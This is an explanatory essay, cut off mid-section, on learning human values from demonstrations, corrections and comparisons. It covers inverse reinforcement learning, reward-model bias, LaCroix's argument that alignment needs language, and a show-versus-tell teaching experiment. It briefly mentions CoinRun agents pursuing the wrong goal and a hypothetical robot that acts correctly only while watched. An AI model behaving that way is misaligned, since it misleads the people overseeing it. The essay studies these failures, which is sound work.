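# Can AI systems learn human values from demonstrations and other wordless feedback?

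## What wordless feedback is and what "enough information" means

Methods for learning from human feedback let people train an AI system without writing out its objective. Much of that feedback is wordless. People perform a task while the system records it, push a robot's arm aside, pick the better of two results or click a thumbs-up. Researchers turned to such signals because objectives are hard to specify. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, contrast chess, where a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, with cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, which have no obvious scoring rule. Researchers disagree about how much AI systems can learn about human values from wordless signals, and according to one philosophical argument, no system can come to share those values without language.

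### Four ways to teach a robot about a kitchen

Suppose a household robot has to put things away in one person's kitchen. People keep things in different places for different reasons. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) proposes four reasons: spatial practicality, habitual convenience, semantic coherence (keeping related things together) and commonsense appropriateness. A mug beside the kettle could be there for any of these reasons.

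The owner can teach the robot by unpacking the shopping while it records which shelf each item goes on. A demonstration is a record of someone doing a task, from which a system learns. Sometimes the finished shelf alone gives the robot enough evidence to work with. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025) presents a dataset of real users' arrangements from tasks such as stocking a pantry and organising a fridge. The robot has to infer a user's preferences from earlier and current arrangements, without explicit instruction.

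The owner can also correct the robot by hand, for example by pushing its arm down when it lifts a cast-iron pan towards a high shelf. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) argue that the robot should treat such a push as evidence about the owner's preferences in general, not just as a change to its current movement.

The robot can also lay out the same shelf in two ways and let the owner choose. This choice is a preference comparison, a judgement that one of two behaviours or results is better, given without a reason. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers favour comparisons because they assume people find them easier than absolute scores, such as marks from 1 to 10.

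Finally, the owner can approve or frown. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, recorded people's faces while they watched an agent perform a task imperfectly, and trained a neural network to connect the expressions with how well the agent was doing. The network could then use live reactions to improve the agent's behaviour, and could also be used to judge the movements of a robot arm. *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes in a Learning from Demonstration Task* (2016) reports that people smiled and nodded after correct behaviour, and frowned and averted their eyes after errors. But some people were much more expressive than others, and some reactions did not match what the robot had done. Even deliberate feedback needs interpreting. Jeon and colleagues point to studies in which people rewarded and punished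 a robot relative to what they had expected of it, so the same shelf might get approval when the owner expected little and a frown when the owner expected more.

### Inferring an objective and copying actions

A reward function is a rule that gives each situation or action a number for how good it is. For the kitchen, it might be three times the share of everyday items within arm's reach, plus one times the share of items standing beside their own kind. The weights, 3 and 1, mean this owner cares more about reach than grouping. A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation. For example, when the agent is holding a clean mug, it goes to the hook by the kettle.

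Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for a policy that scores well on it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with observed behaviour and infers the reward function that would explain it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell stated the problem in 1998, and *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) reproduces his formulation. The learner has measurements of an agent's behaviour over time and in varied circumstances, measurements of the agent's sensory inputs, and a model of the physical world, including the agent's body. From these it must determine the reward function that the agent is optimising.

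A simpler approach is behaviour cloning, in which the system learns a direct mapping from situations to the demonstrator's actions without estimating the objective. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, illustrate the difference with a robot that must cross a city quickly after seeing an expert's routes. A copier learns to turn right at a certain intersection, but has no guidance at an intersection the expert never visited. An IRL system might instead learn that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, a preference it can also apply to streets outside the demonstrations. Small errors can also take a copier into situations the expert never got into, where it makes larger errors.

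The city example is a textbook illustration, not an experiment, and it makes IRL look a little better than it is. Copying takes little computation, and Gammelli and colleagues describe a standard way to fix its failures, in which the robot acts, the expert says what they would have done in the situations it reached, and the robot is retrained. Most IRL algorithms, by contrast, have to find a new policy each time they revise their estimate of the reward. But IRL produces a statement of the objective that can be used in another kitchen or by a differently built robot.

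Jeon and colleagues fit all four kinds of kitchen feedback into one formula by treating each as a choice from a set of options. The person may see the options, as with two shelves, or the learner may have to assume them, as with all the ways the owner could have unpacked the bag. Under a reward function r, the person picks option c with probability

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

Here r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that option c stands for, the sum runs over every option c′, and β measures how reliably the person picks better options. At β = 0 the choice is random; as β grows, the best option wins almost every time. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still uses this model for demonstrations, comparisons and corrections alike. The learner then applies Bayes' rule:

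P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r) · P(r)

The last factor is the prior, which is what the learner assumes about likely objectives before it sees any feedback. Suppose experience of other households makes "group by type" four times as likely as "group by meal". The owner then puts tinned tomatoes next to the pasta, which they would do with probability 0.8 if they group by meal and 0.2 if they group by type. The odds in favour of "group by type" drop from 4 to 1 to even. A learner that started with even odds would now favour "group by meal" by 4 to 1. If the owner put the tin there only because the tin shelf was full, both learners have drawn the wrong lesson, because they assumed the wrong set of options.

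### Counting information in bits

A bit is the amount of information that halves a set of equally likely possibilities. Suppose the owner's objective depends on three two-way choices: whether to group things by type or by meal, whether to keep the worktop clear, and whether to store heavy things low. There are then 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible objectives. If the robot offers comparisons that split the remaining candidates evenly, the first answer leaves four, the second two and the third one. Identifying one objective among eight therefore takes three bits, and identifying one among 1,024 takes only ten.

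Real answers often yield less than a bit. If only one of the eight objectives would favour the left-hand shelf, the answer gives about 0.54 bits on average, since seven times in eight it rules out only one candidate. Some questions give no information, and *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) avoids them by having the robot pick the query with the highest expected information gain. Mistakes also reduce the information in an answer. Metz and colleagues mention earlier work that simulated human error by flipping 10% of the answers. At that rate, even a perfectly chosen question yields about 0.53 bits, so the robot needs around six answers instead of three to get its three bits.

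A demonstration can give more than one bit of information. Jeon and colleagues use the example of a small grid world with a goal and a rug that might get dirty. When a person picks the path around the rug over the path across it, the choice rules out every reward function on which walking on the rug is good. It gives no information about the goal, because both paths end there. A demonstration rules out more, because the person chose that path over all the others, including those that never reach the goal. In their experiments, demonstrations were the most informative feedback early on, and comparisons became better later, for fine-tuning. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* supports that order with a proof that, under its model of human choice, demonstrations followed by well-chosen comparisons give at least as much information as the reverse.

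The size of a signal is a poor guide to how much it reveals about a person's objective, however. An owner who puts ten items into four cupboards chooses one of about a million arrangements, which conveys about 20 bits. If the robot is considering eight possible objectives, at most three of those bits can be about the objective, and the arrangement can't distinguish two objectives that would both lead to it.

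Real objectives also don't come as a list of eight. According to *EgoAsk* (2026), a household robot may need to know who owns a user's belongings, what emotional value they hold and what part they play in daily routines, as well as where they go. If a robot's eight candidate objectives concern only position, three bits of feedback can lead it to the best of the eight, but it will never learn that a chipped bowl is an heirloom, however many comparisons it asks for.

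### Three meanings of "enough"

Whether a signal provides enough information depends on what the information is for, and researchers have studied at least three versions of this question.

One question is whether the signal could identify the objective in principle, even if the robot had watched the owner forever and knew exactly how the kitchen works. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) examines whether the reward function behind an optimal policy can be deduced when the environment is known. In general it cannot, because several reward functions may fit the same behaviour equally well. This is called reward ambiguity, and it remains however long the robot watches the same behaviour in the same kitchen.

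Another question is whether a practical amount of data would be enough. Ng and Russell (2000) already separated the two questions in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Two of their algorithms assume that the learner knows the whole policy, and the third works from a finite set of observed trajectories, which they call the more realistic case. Practical amounts vary enormously. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project that fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16–24%. A kitchen robot will have far fewer examples. If it can learn from its owner unpacking a dozen bags of shopping, that is only because its prior already excludes most objectives, so any claim that a signal is efficient is partly a claim about the prior.

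The remaining question is generalisation, meaning whether the system will act well in new situations. Neither generalisation nor identification guarantees the other. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that a learner can perform nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's reward function, without ever recovering that function. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, with a weight vector w of length at most 1, and let μ be the vector of expected feature totals under a policy. The policy's value is then w · μ. If the learner's μ is within a distance ε of the expert's, their values differ by at most ε, whatever the weights are.

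That guarantee holds only for the environment in which the learner matched the expert. Rawat and Rust show that reward functions which agree on behaviour in one environment can prescribe different behaviour in another, where actions have different consequences. If the low cupboards in the old kitchen were also the ones by the sink, "heavy things low" and "heavy things near the sink" would produce the same arrangement. The robot's choice between them would matter only once the owner moved to a kitchen with a different layout.

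The right reward function in training does not guarantee good behaviour either. Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment*, describe goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a different goal from the one its training was meant to instil. Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which agents were correctly rewarded for collecting a coin. When researchers moved the coin, trained agents often ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

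### The click and the text around it

A click on the better of two answers is a non-linguistic signal because the click itself is not a sentence, but there may be a lot of language around it. The rater may have read written guidelines on what "better" means, the two answers may be text, and the system that learns from the click may already have been trained on a lot of writing. Language can also play a part in the tidying robot's inferences. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* proposes a system that uses a large language model, so whatever the model learned from text about pantries influences its inference about where this user keeps the rice.

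The same feedback can teach different values depending on the model that learns from it. A reward model learns from people's comparisons to score answers, and developers usually build one by further training an existing language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models built on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama families of language models. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Gemma-based model ranked variants of "Love" highest and a Llama-based model ranked variants of "Freedom" highest, although one developer had trained both on the same preference data. The researchers then trained their own pairs of reward models, one from each family, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the families narrowed during the first third of training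 and then stopped closing. They traced the difference to the word probabilities of the original language models, before any preference training.

With roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, the difference between Gemma and Llama largely disappeared in these runs, but models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both. The tests show that identical wordless feedback can leave two systems with different values. They do not measure how much of a chatbot's overall conduct comes from text, because they covered mainly one-word answers and a few dimensions of value.

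In the terms of the kitchen example, a language model's prior comes from text. If a chatbot trained on clicks behaves considerately, it may have learned consideration from the clicks, or the clicks may only have selected it from dispositions the model had already learned from text, which takes far less information. The same uncertainty applies to its faults. An experiment on a system never trained on text better isolates what the clicks contribute, provided the people clicking had no written instructions about what to look for.

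## The argument that alignment requires language

In *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (*Philosophical Studies*, December 2024), the philosopher Travis LaCroix argues that robust value alignment requires linguistic communication, and that wordless signals can never be enough for anything but simple values.

LaCroix claims that language is necessary for alignment, not that it is sufficient, and accepts that people who share a language often fail to align their values. A counterexample would therefore be a system that is robustly aligned and has no language, rather than a chatbot that misbehaves.

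The claim is also limited to robust alignment, by which LaCroix means alignment in complex environments between agents with complex incentives. LaCroix allows that simple signals can align simple values. A robot that only has to keep pans on low shelves could learn this from a few pushes on its arm, but one that has to serve a whole family for years, with its guests, secrets, quarrels and changes of mind, would need robust alignment.

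LaCroix uses "linguistic communication" to mean, roughly, natural language, and the argument relies mostly on the fact that language is compositional. In a compositional system, the meaning of an expression depends on the meanings of its parts and on how the speaker combines them. "Put the bowl on the pan" and "put the pan on the bowl" contain the same words but mean different things. Suppose a robot's owner has 20 words for kinds of object, 10 for places and 5 for occasions. These 35 words make 20 × 10 × 5 = 1,000 instructions, such as "when guests come, put the glasses on the table". If signals had no parts, the owner would need 1,000 of them, and the robot would have to learn each one. Learning one new word for a place lets the robot follow another 100 instructions the first time it hears them. Speakers can also put phrases inside other phrases ("the shelf above the cupboard by the door"),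 so there is no longest instruction. This is why LaCroix thinks language can convey a goal to any degree of detail.

### The argument from unequal information

LaCroix's first argument has three premises:

1. The value alignment problem for AI is a type of principal-agent problem.
2. Principal-agent problems are problems of information transfer, not of conflicting values as such.
3. Language is a uniquely robust and flexible way to transfer information, to any degree of detail.

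LaCroix concludes that agents need language to solve complex cases of the alignment problem.

A principal-agent problem can arise whenever one party (the principal) appoints another (the agent) to act on their behalf, as shareholders do with a manager. With AI, the principal is a person or group and the agent is the AI system.

The second premise comes from economics. Suppose an owner hires a cleaner who would rather nap, and who dislikes cleaning the kitchen as much as losing £40. If the owner can see what the cleaner does, the owner can offer £60 for a clean kitchen and nothing otherwise. The cleaner then gains £20 by cleaning and nothing by napping, so the kitchen gets cleaned even though their interests still conflict. If the owner can't tell whether the cleaner has worked and pays £60 either way, the cleaner gains £60 by napping and only £20 by cleaning, so the cleaner naps. LaCroix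 cites a general result from the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort that when the agent has no private information, the principal can offer a contract that controls the agent perfectly, even if the agent wants something else. So conflicting values are not enough to create a principal-agent problem.

The nap is a hidden action, which creates a problem economists call moral hazard. A job applicant who knows more about their own skills than the employer does has hidden knowledge, which leads to adverse selection. Problems can also arise when both sides know the facts but no third party, such as a court, can verify them, because either side can then misrepresent what happened.

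A principal-agent problem doesn't require conflicting values either. In an example LaCroix got from Aydin Mohseni, the principal chooses a number and the agent has to guess it. Both get a payoff if the guess is right, so they want the same thing. But if there are 1,024 numbers to choose from, an agent guessing at random will fail 1,023 times out of 1,024.

The game shows that a shared goal isn't enough. It's much weaker evidence that the players need language, because the agent is only missing ten bits of information. The agent could point to the middle of a number line, and the principal could tilt their head towards the half that contains the number. If they repeated this with the remaining half each time, the agent would have the number after ten tilts. LaCroix remarks that simple signalling games have a similar structure, and players of those games can do well with a few signals and no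 grammar.

### Whether the economics carries over to AI

LaCroix has since qualified the second premise. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix 2026) points out that a human agent comes to a job with their own values, but an AI system has only the objective function that people program into it. (An objective function is the formula that training optimises, such as a reward function.) Because no one can specify such a function completely and correctly, LaCroix now writes that misaligned objectives can cause the problem by themselves in AI, although they can't in economics. The 2024 paper's definition of the alignment problem already suggested this, since it lets the problem arise from either a wrong objective or unequal information. If a wrong objective is enough, the second premise is true of cleaners and managers but false of AI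 systems.

One could repair the premise by describing a wrong objective as an information problem, since the designers know roughly what they want and the system doesn't. But this changes which side has the missing information. The cleaner has information the owner wants, whereas in the number game, and when a robot learns someone's values, the principal has information the agent wants. Language is a good way for an owner to tell a robot what they want, but a less obvious way to find out what the robot did, since a cleaner who did no work can also say that the kitchen is clean. The owner would do better to look at the kitchen, and some information problems in AI likewise call for inspection more than conversation.

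In *Travis LaCroix, Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, a review of LaCroix's book, the philosopher Rune Nyrup (2026) doubts the analogy for a related reason. In the usual principal-agent problem, the agent knows more about their own behaviour and abilities than the principal does. An AI system may have no such information about itself, or may be unable to use it as a person would, and Nyrup warns that relying on the analogy risks unnecessary anthropomorphism. A job applicant can tell a hiring committee about their skills, but a robot may have no information about how it will behave in an unfamiliar kitchen, and language can't give its owner information that the robot lacks.

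Nyrup does accept the part of LaCroix's account that concerns objectives, which is that AI systems often work from poor stand-ins for what people want, and suggests keeping the name "value alignment problem" for that part alone. If LaCroix adopted this suggestion, the argument that alignment requires language would no longer include its second premise. It would then depend on whether people can give a system the right objective without language.

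### From "uniquely robust" to "necessary"

Even if the first two premises hold, the third is only that language is the best channel, while the conclusion requires every other channel to fail. LaCroix tries to close this gap by arguing that a more complex difference in information requires a richer channel. But simple signals can be combined. Twenty tilts of the head can pick out one number among about a million, and forty can pick out one among about a trillion, so a complex objective might just require many tilts.

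LaCroix could reply that a long series of coded signals is already a language. That is true of Morse code, whose dots and dashes spell words. It's less clearly true of the head-tilts, which follow no grammar and get their meaning from where the agent is pointing.

A better defence of the third premise is that language lets a person add a possibility the learner had not considered. A learner can use choices between options only to work out which of its existing hypotheses is right. With language, a person could tell even a robot whose hypotheses are all about positions that a bowl is an heirloom, by saying "my grandmother made that bowl." This still doesn't show that language is necessary, because a learner with a wide enough range of hypotheses might manage without the sentence. But that range would have to come from somewhere, and in current AI systems much of it came from text.

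A defender of the claim might instead count any general and systematic way of passing on information as a language. This would protect the main claim but make it nearly true by definition. If a system learned complex values from nothing but gestures and choices, those gestures and choices would count as a language. The claim would then no longer settle whether people have to talk to AI systems.

LaCroix also has a weaker fallback claim, that language is highly valuable for aligning values. The three premises support this claim much better, even after the qualifications about AI. If language is necessary, then demonstrations, comparisons and ratings can never produce robust alignment without it. If it is only very valuable, the questions for researchers are how much more feedback a system needs without language and which mistakes remain.

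### The argument from brittle objectives

LaCroix's other argument begins with the history of AI. Early researchers wrote down knowledge as explicit rules. This worked for small problems but became unmanageable as the number of contingencies grew, since even twenty yes-or-no conditions produce more than a million possible situations. Machine learning did better because systems could learn much of what they needed from data. But LaCroix points out that people still write the objective function by hand, so a system can adapt its behavior while its goal stays fixed. LaCroix argues by analogy that objectives should become flexible too, and that the system needs a continuing source of information about people's values because those values change.

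The history LaCroix relies on partly supports the opposite conclusion. On LaCroix's account, learned systems succeeded where rules had failed because people find it difficult to put their intuitive knowledge into verbal rules. If people's knowledge of their own values is similar, they won't be able to put much of it into words either, and a system might learn it better from examples. Someone can see that a shelf looks wrong without being able to say why. LaCroix could answer that the owner doesn't have to state rules in a conversation. The owner can say "no, that looks cluttered", see what the robot does next and try again. That seems right, but then conversation works partly because it allows repeated correction, which the owner can also provide by moving things by hand.

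Inverse reinforcement learning looks like an exception to the argument, because the system learns its objective from behaviour instead of receiving it from a programmer. LaCroix rejects this apparent exception for three main reasons.

The first is reward ambiguity, which computer scientists have also studied formally. LaCroix concludes from it that behaviour is too ambiguous to ensure alignment.

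LaCroix's next reason is that behaviour is only a proxy for values, an argument that draws on an older dispute in economics. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed studying consumers through what they buy, an approach economists call revealed preference theory. If a shopper takes apples when pears cost the same, the shopper has revealed a preference for apples, and the economist doesn't have to speculate about anyone's mind. Critics, including Amartya Sen, have questioned how far choices reveal what people prefer. A choice depends on what a person believes as well as what they want. An owner who puts an heirloom bowl in the dishwasher may not know that the glaze will come off. Habit or politeness can also lead people to choose things they don't much want.

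LaCroix adds that IRL falsely assumes the observed behaviour is optimal. That isn't true of the whole field. Jeon and colleagues' formula, for example, allows for people sometimes choosing worse options. But it treats mistakes as random, whereas the owner will repeat the mistake about the glaze at every wash. Systematic errors like this are a serious problem for IRL and have led to a separate impossibility theorem.

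Words are also proxies for values, though. People say they want to cook more vegetables and then order pizza, or tell a guest they don't mind where the mugs go and move them back afterwards. If being a proxy made behaviour useless as evidence about values, speech would be useless too. It is more reasonable to conclude that the two kinds of evidence are unreliable in different ways, so a system could use each to check the other. That supports using language alongside behaviour, which again is weaker than the claim that alignment requires language.

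LaCroix's third reason is that it takes longer to learn someone's preferences by watching them than by asking. An owner can say "group things by type, keep the worktop clear and put heavy things low" in a few seconds, which is quicker than answering a series of comparisons. Being faster ordinarily makes a method more valuable but not necessary. To show that language is necessary, LaCroix appeals to high-stakes cases, in which nobody can wait to observe enough behaviour. LaCroix argues that training in advance won't help because values change over time.

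A hospital robot should not have to observe real overdoses to learn about them, but people can also give wordless feedback on simulated events. A system can show people two simulated outcomes and ask them to pick one, and it can ask again when their values change. How well this works depends on the quality of the simulation and on whether anyone thought to simulate the dangerous case. A person who can use language can mention a danger that the simulation left out.

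Researchers have also developed models in which the objective is not fixed. In an assistance game, as LaCroix describes it, a person and an AI system cooperate, but the system has to infer the person's preferences from limited signals, and each may know things about the world that the other doesn't. The signals don't have to be sentences. Because the system can keep revising its estimate of what the person wants, rigidity is a much smaller problem than it was for rule-based AI, though ambiguity remains a problem.

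### Rules, sentences and quaddition

To explain why behaviour is ambiguous, LaCroix says in a footnote that the difficulty for IRL is effectively identical to the rule-following problem. This problem comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, and most philosophers now discuss it in the form Saul Kripke gave it in 1982. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out Kripke's example. Suppose someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" they have always meant quaddition, an operation that gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If so, the right answer would be 5. Every sum the person has done fits both operations, and the sceptic challenges them to find any fact that shows they meant addition.

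For example, everything a kitchen's owner has done so far may fit the rule "heavy things go low", and would then also fit "heavy things go low until next January, and high from then on".

Kripke's example is a problem for LaCroix because it is about the meaning of a word. If the owner tells the robot "keep heavy things low", the sceptic can still suggest that by "low" the owner has always meant "low until next January, and high from then on". If the owner adds another instruction to explain the first, the sceptic can reinterpret that one too. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, write that the sceptic's argument "applies to any linguistic expression". They use it against the idea that a finite record of how people have used a word, such as the text a language model learns from, fixes how to use it in new cases. The Internet Encyclopedia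 of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* states the sceptical conclusion more broadly, as the claim that no fact about a speaker's behaviour, mind or social life determines what the speaker means.

In *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, Badea and Artus (2021) draw a lesson from Wittgenstein that is almost the reverse of LaCroix's. They argue that any rule people give to a machine in symbols is open to endless interpretations, because no rule can contain the criteria for its own application. Their example is the "flying wedge" in American football, in which a whole team linked arms in front of the ball carrier and charged. The rules allowed the tactic, but the sport banned it because it was dangerous and dull, and because it stifled the skill and flair that the game was meant to encourage but the rules had never mentioned. Badea and Artus conclude that machines need values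 that rules can't express, and one of the remedies they propose is an approach they call "Show, not Tell".

Kripke's own solution relies on a community, where an answer counts as correct because it survives the way people check and correct one another. People can do this without words, as an owner does by moving the pan back to the low shelf. A language comes with a community of speakers, which might seem to help LaCroix, but if correction is what matters, it's hard to see why it would have to be verbal.

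LaCroix's argument would be stronger without the comparison to Kripke's rule-following problem, which affects words and actions equally and so gives language no advantage over behaviour. Kripke's sceptic relies on hypotheses that nobody believes, whereas IRL often fails to decide between sensible ones. In a kitchen where the low cupboards are by the sink, for example, the rule could be "heavy things low" or "heavy things near the sink". Language has an advantage in ordinary cases like this, because a single sentence would normally settle the question, while further demonstrations in the same kitchen might never do so.

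### Infants, animals and mind-reading

LaCroix treats human children as a proof of concept for alignment. Parents produce new agents with human-level intelligence, whose values may differ from theirs and over whom they have limited control. They still pass on much of what they care about. LaCroix attributes much of this to language and points to psychological research that links children's language to their understanding of other minds. Words, for instance, convey far more about what people think and feel than glances and gestures do.

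But a baby and a parent manage feeding, comfort and play before the baby can say anything. LaCroix describes the link between language and understanding other minds as running in both directions, and accepts that communication depends to some extent on joint attention and common knowledge. When a parent looks at the stove and says "hot", the word only helps a child who follows the parent's gaze and realises the parent means the stove. If people have to share some attention and some goals before words can work, then language can't be the source of all alignment. Social animals are a further difficulty, since wolves hunt together and help raise each other's pups without anything like a compositional language.

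LaCroix can reply that these values are simple, so simple signals are enough. LaCroix also accepts that partners with enough common ground can commit to a joint project without complex language, but argues that they need richer language as the common ground shrinks. Wolves in a pack have similar bodies and needs, and babies have a lot in common with their parents, but an AI system might have very little in common with anyone. This difference is a good explanation of why wolves might succeed where a machine would fail.

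It also makes language look like one of several possible remedies for a lack of common ground. Another is a good prior, since a system that began with accurate assumptions about people would need fewer signals from any particular person. Today's chatbots get their priors largely from human writing, so language would still have played a part, but users would not necessarily have to explain anything. The reply also depends on some independent way of telling simple values from complex ones. Without that, LaCroix could call any values simple if a creature or machine learned them without language, and no evidence could count against the claim.

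Another objection is that if a machine could read people's thoughts directly from their brains, the principal's values would no longer be private, even though nobody had communicated them. A defender of LaCroix's claim could reply that thought is itself language-like. This is a version of the language of thought hypothesis, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor defended. The hypothesis holds that people think in mental symbols that combine much as words do. On this view, a machine that read thoughts would be reading a language.

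The hypothesis is controversial, and the reply has a problem even if the hypothesis is true. The main claim is about linguistic *communication*, which in LaCroix's 2024 paper means something close to natural language. A person whose brain is being scanned isn't communicating, and the scanner picks up a physical signal, not a sentence. Calling this linguistic communication stretches the term. Mind-reading also wouldn't get around the rule-following problem. As Paul Boghossian observes in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the sceptical arguments, if they work at all, work as well against the content of thoughts as against the content of sentences.

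### Whether language models have the language that alignment needs

In 2024 LaCroix thought that systems that can converse were not good news for alignment, even if alignment needs language. Language models learn to predict plausible words, and LaCroix sides with researchers who hold that nobody can learn meaning from the form of text alone. On this view, a chatbot's output is in a real sense literally meaningless, and people project meaning onto it, as they did with the simple chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s. LaCroix also warns against confusing usefulness with alignment. Training on human feedback made language models commercially viable, but that doesn't show that they have humanity's values. LaCroix also raises the possibility that mastering language is as hard as building human-level AI, and says this would suggest that suitably complex systems can't be aligned at all.

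However, LaCroix also writes that the arguments require only a *functional* understanding of language. A system has this if it can do with language what someone who understands it can do, whatever happens inside the system. By that standard, LaCroix's assessment is out of date. By late 2026, leading models could carry out long written instructions, complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and write new mathematical proofs that computers then checked. It's difficult to see how a system could do these things without keeping track of what sentences mean and how their parts fit together.

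Some critics would not accept the functional standard. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that producing output that fits a pattern is different from following a rule, because following a rule means taking part in a practice where others can evaluate and correct what one does. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) takes the other side, arguing that critics who ask for "deep structure" or "grounded meaning" are imposing the requirements of their own theories. LaCroix doesn't need to settle this dispute, because an argument about transferring information only requires that the information gets through.

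Researchers can test whether it does get through. Barman and colleagues gave language models a written procedure for adding two numbers digit by digit and asked them to write out every step. Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but followed the procedure correctly in only 24 of those 90 cases. With 35-digit numbers, it got 39 of 100 right. The models in this study were much weaker than the best of 2026, so the scores are weak evidence of what those can do. But the gap between right answers and correctly followed instructions would matter for values too. A household robot could do the right thing every time its owner looked while following a rule that the owner never gave it.

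A system can also understand an instruction perfectly and still not carry it out. Better language skills remove LaCroix's main reason for pessimism about language models, but they don't show that the models are aligned, and LaCroix never claimed they would.

LaCroix says that if a future model showed real understanding and brought us closer to aligned AI, this would be further evidence for the main claim. It would be weak evidence. If the claim is true, every robustly aligned system has language. But even if it's false, most aligned systems would probably have language, because developers build most of their leading general-purpose systems on language models. If nine in ten would, for example, then finding one aligned system that uses language would move someone from even odds to only 10 to 9 in favour of the claim. Researchers would learn more by teaching the same thing to similar learners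 with and without language, and seeing what the second group fails to learn. Experiments with human teachers and learners come closer to that comparison.

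## People teaching people: showing against telling

To compare showing with telling, psychologists can have some people teach a rule by demonstrating it and others teach the same rule in words. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) did this in *Show or tell?*, using an online game for two strangers. The learner steered a character around a screen to collect coloured shapes, some worth 1 point and others −1, but couldn't see what each shape was worth. The teacher could see the shapes and their values but couldn't collect any. As in LaCroix's number-guessing game, the players had the same goal but one of them lacked information.

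Each pair played ten rounds. The screen had five objects in each corner. The learner had 30 seconds to study it, then 8 seconds to collect objects while the teacher watched. Both players then saw the score, and the teacher gave a lesson. Some teachers typed messages, which the learner couldn't answer. The others replayed the same screen while the learner watched.

Every object was blue or pink, square or triangular, and solid or hollow, so there were eight kinds. The easiest rules used one feature to set an object's value. For example, blue objects might be worth 1 point and pink objects −1. The intermediate rules combined two features, and one teacher described such a rule as "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes". The hardest rules needed all three. The researchers graded the rules by Boolean complexity, the number of times the shortest logical formula for a rule mentions a feature.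 The easiest rules scored 1, the intermediate rules 4 and the hardest 6.

After the last round, learners stated the value of each of the eight kinds. The first experiment had 416 participants, in 208 pairs. Learners who had received messages got more answers right than learners who had watched demonstrations, and the gap grew as the rules became more complex. The researchers fitted a regression in which the log-odds of a right answer depended on the channel (coefficient 0.38), on complexity (−0.29) and on the two together (0.11), all with p < 0.001. They coded language as +1 and demonstration as −1 and measured complexity from its average of 3.67, so for a rule of complexity c the advantage of language in log-odds is

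2 × (0.38 + 0.11 × (c − 3.67))

The odds of a right answer were therefore about 1.2 times as high with language as with demonstrations for the easiest rules, 2.3 times for the intermediate ones and 3.6 times for the hardest. In the same model, going from the easiest rules to the hardest cut the odds of a right answer by about 60% with language and about 85% with demonstrations.

Learners who watched demonstrations tended to infer a simpler rule than the real one. A learner who saw the teacher collect mostly triangles might conclude that all triangles were good and everything else was bad. The statistical evidence for this tendency is weak (p = 0.045), and some teachers may have simplified the rule on purpose, since a roughly correct rule still earns points.

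### What a sentence can name

Eight kinds of object can each be worth 1 or −1, which gives 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, so the learner needs at most eight bits to identify the right one. The sentence about solid pink and hollow blue shapes supplies all of them. Suppose a teacher instead demonstrates the same rule by collecting a solid pink triangle and a solid pink square and avoiding a solid blue square. The learner now has evidence about three kinds, which leaves 32 possible rules. One of these, "pink things are good", is simple and fits everything the learner saw, but it is wrong. The uncollected objects in the other corners don't help much, because the teacher had only eight seconds and may have left good ones behind.

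A sentence can name a single feature, such as pinkness, but a pink triangle is also a triangle, solid and in the top left corner. Sumers and colleagues tested this explanation in a second experiment, with 568 people in 284 pairs. They dropped the hardest rules and hid the objects' shape, colour and fill from some teachers, who could still see where each object was and whether it was worth collecting. The learners still saw everything.

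This made little difference to demonstrations but made teaching by message much less effective (an interaction of 0.34 in log-odds, p < 0.001). With the easiest rules, all the groups mostly learned the rule eventually, but pairs whose teachers wrote messages without seeing the features learned it more slowly and earned fewer points than either group of demonstration pairs. With the intermediate rules, only learners whose teachers wrote messages and could see the features did well.

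The teachers' messages show what went wrong. Teachers who could see the features wrote about colours and shapes, while those who couldn't wrote things like "top left the top 2 are negative". The next screen has different objects in the top left corner, so a learner can use that message only by working out what the two bad objects had in common, just as they would have to from a demonstration. Messages of this kind could still have conveyed the whole rule, and one teacher listed the value of every object in every round. But most teachers who couldn't see the features conveyed less, even though they wrote more.

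Demonstrators hardly needed the features. In 75% of demonstrations (1,078 of 1,430), the teacher simply got the highest possible score, which doesn't require knowing why an object is good. The learner had to work out the reason. With the intermediate rules, people who taught by demonstration rated the game easy and their learners rated it hard, whereas teachers and learners who used messages agreed on how hard it was.

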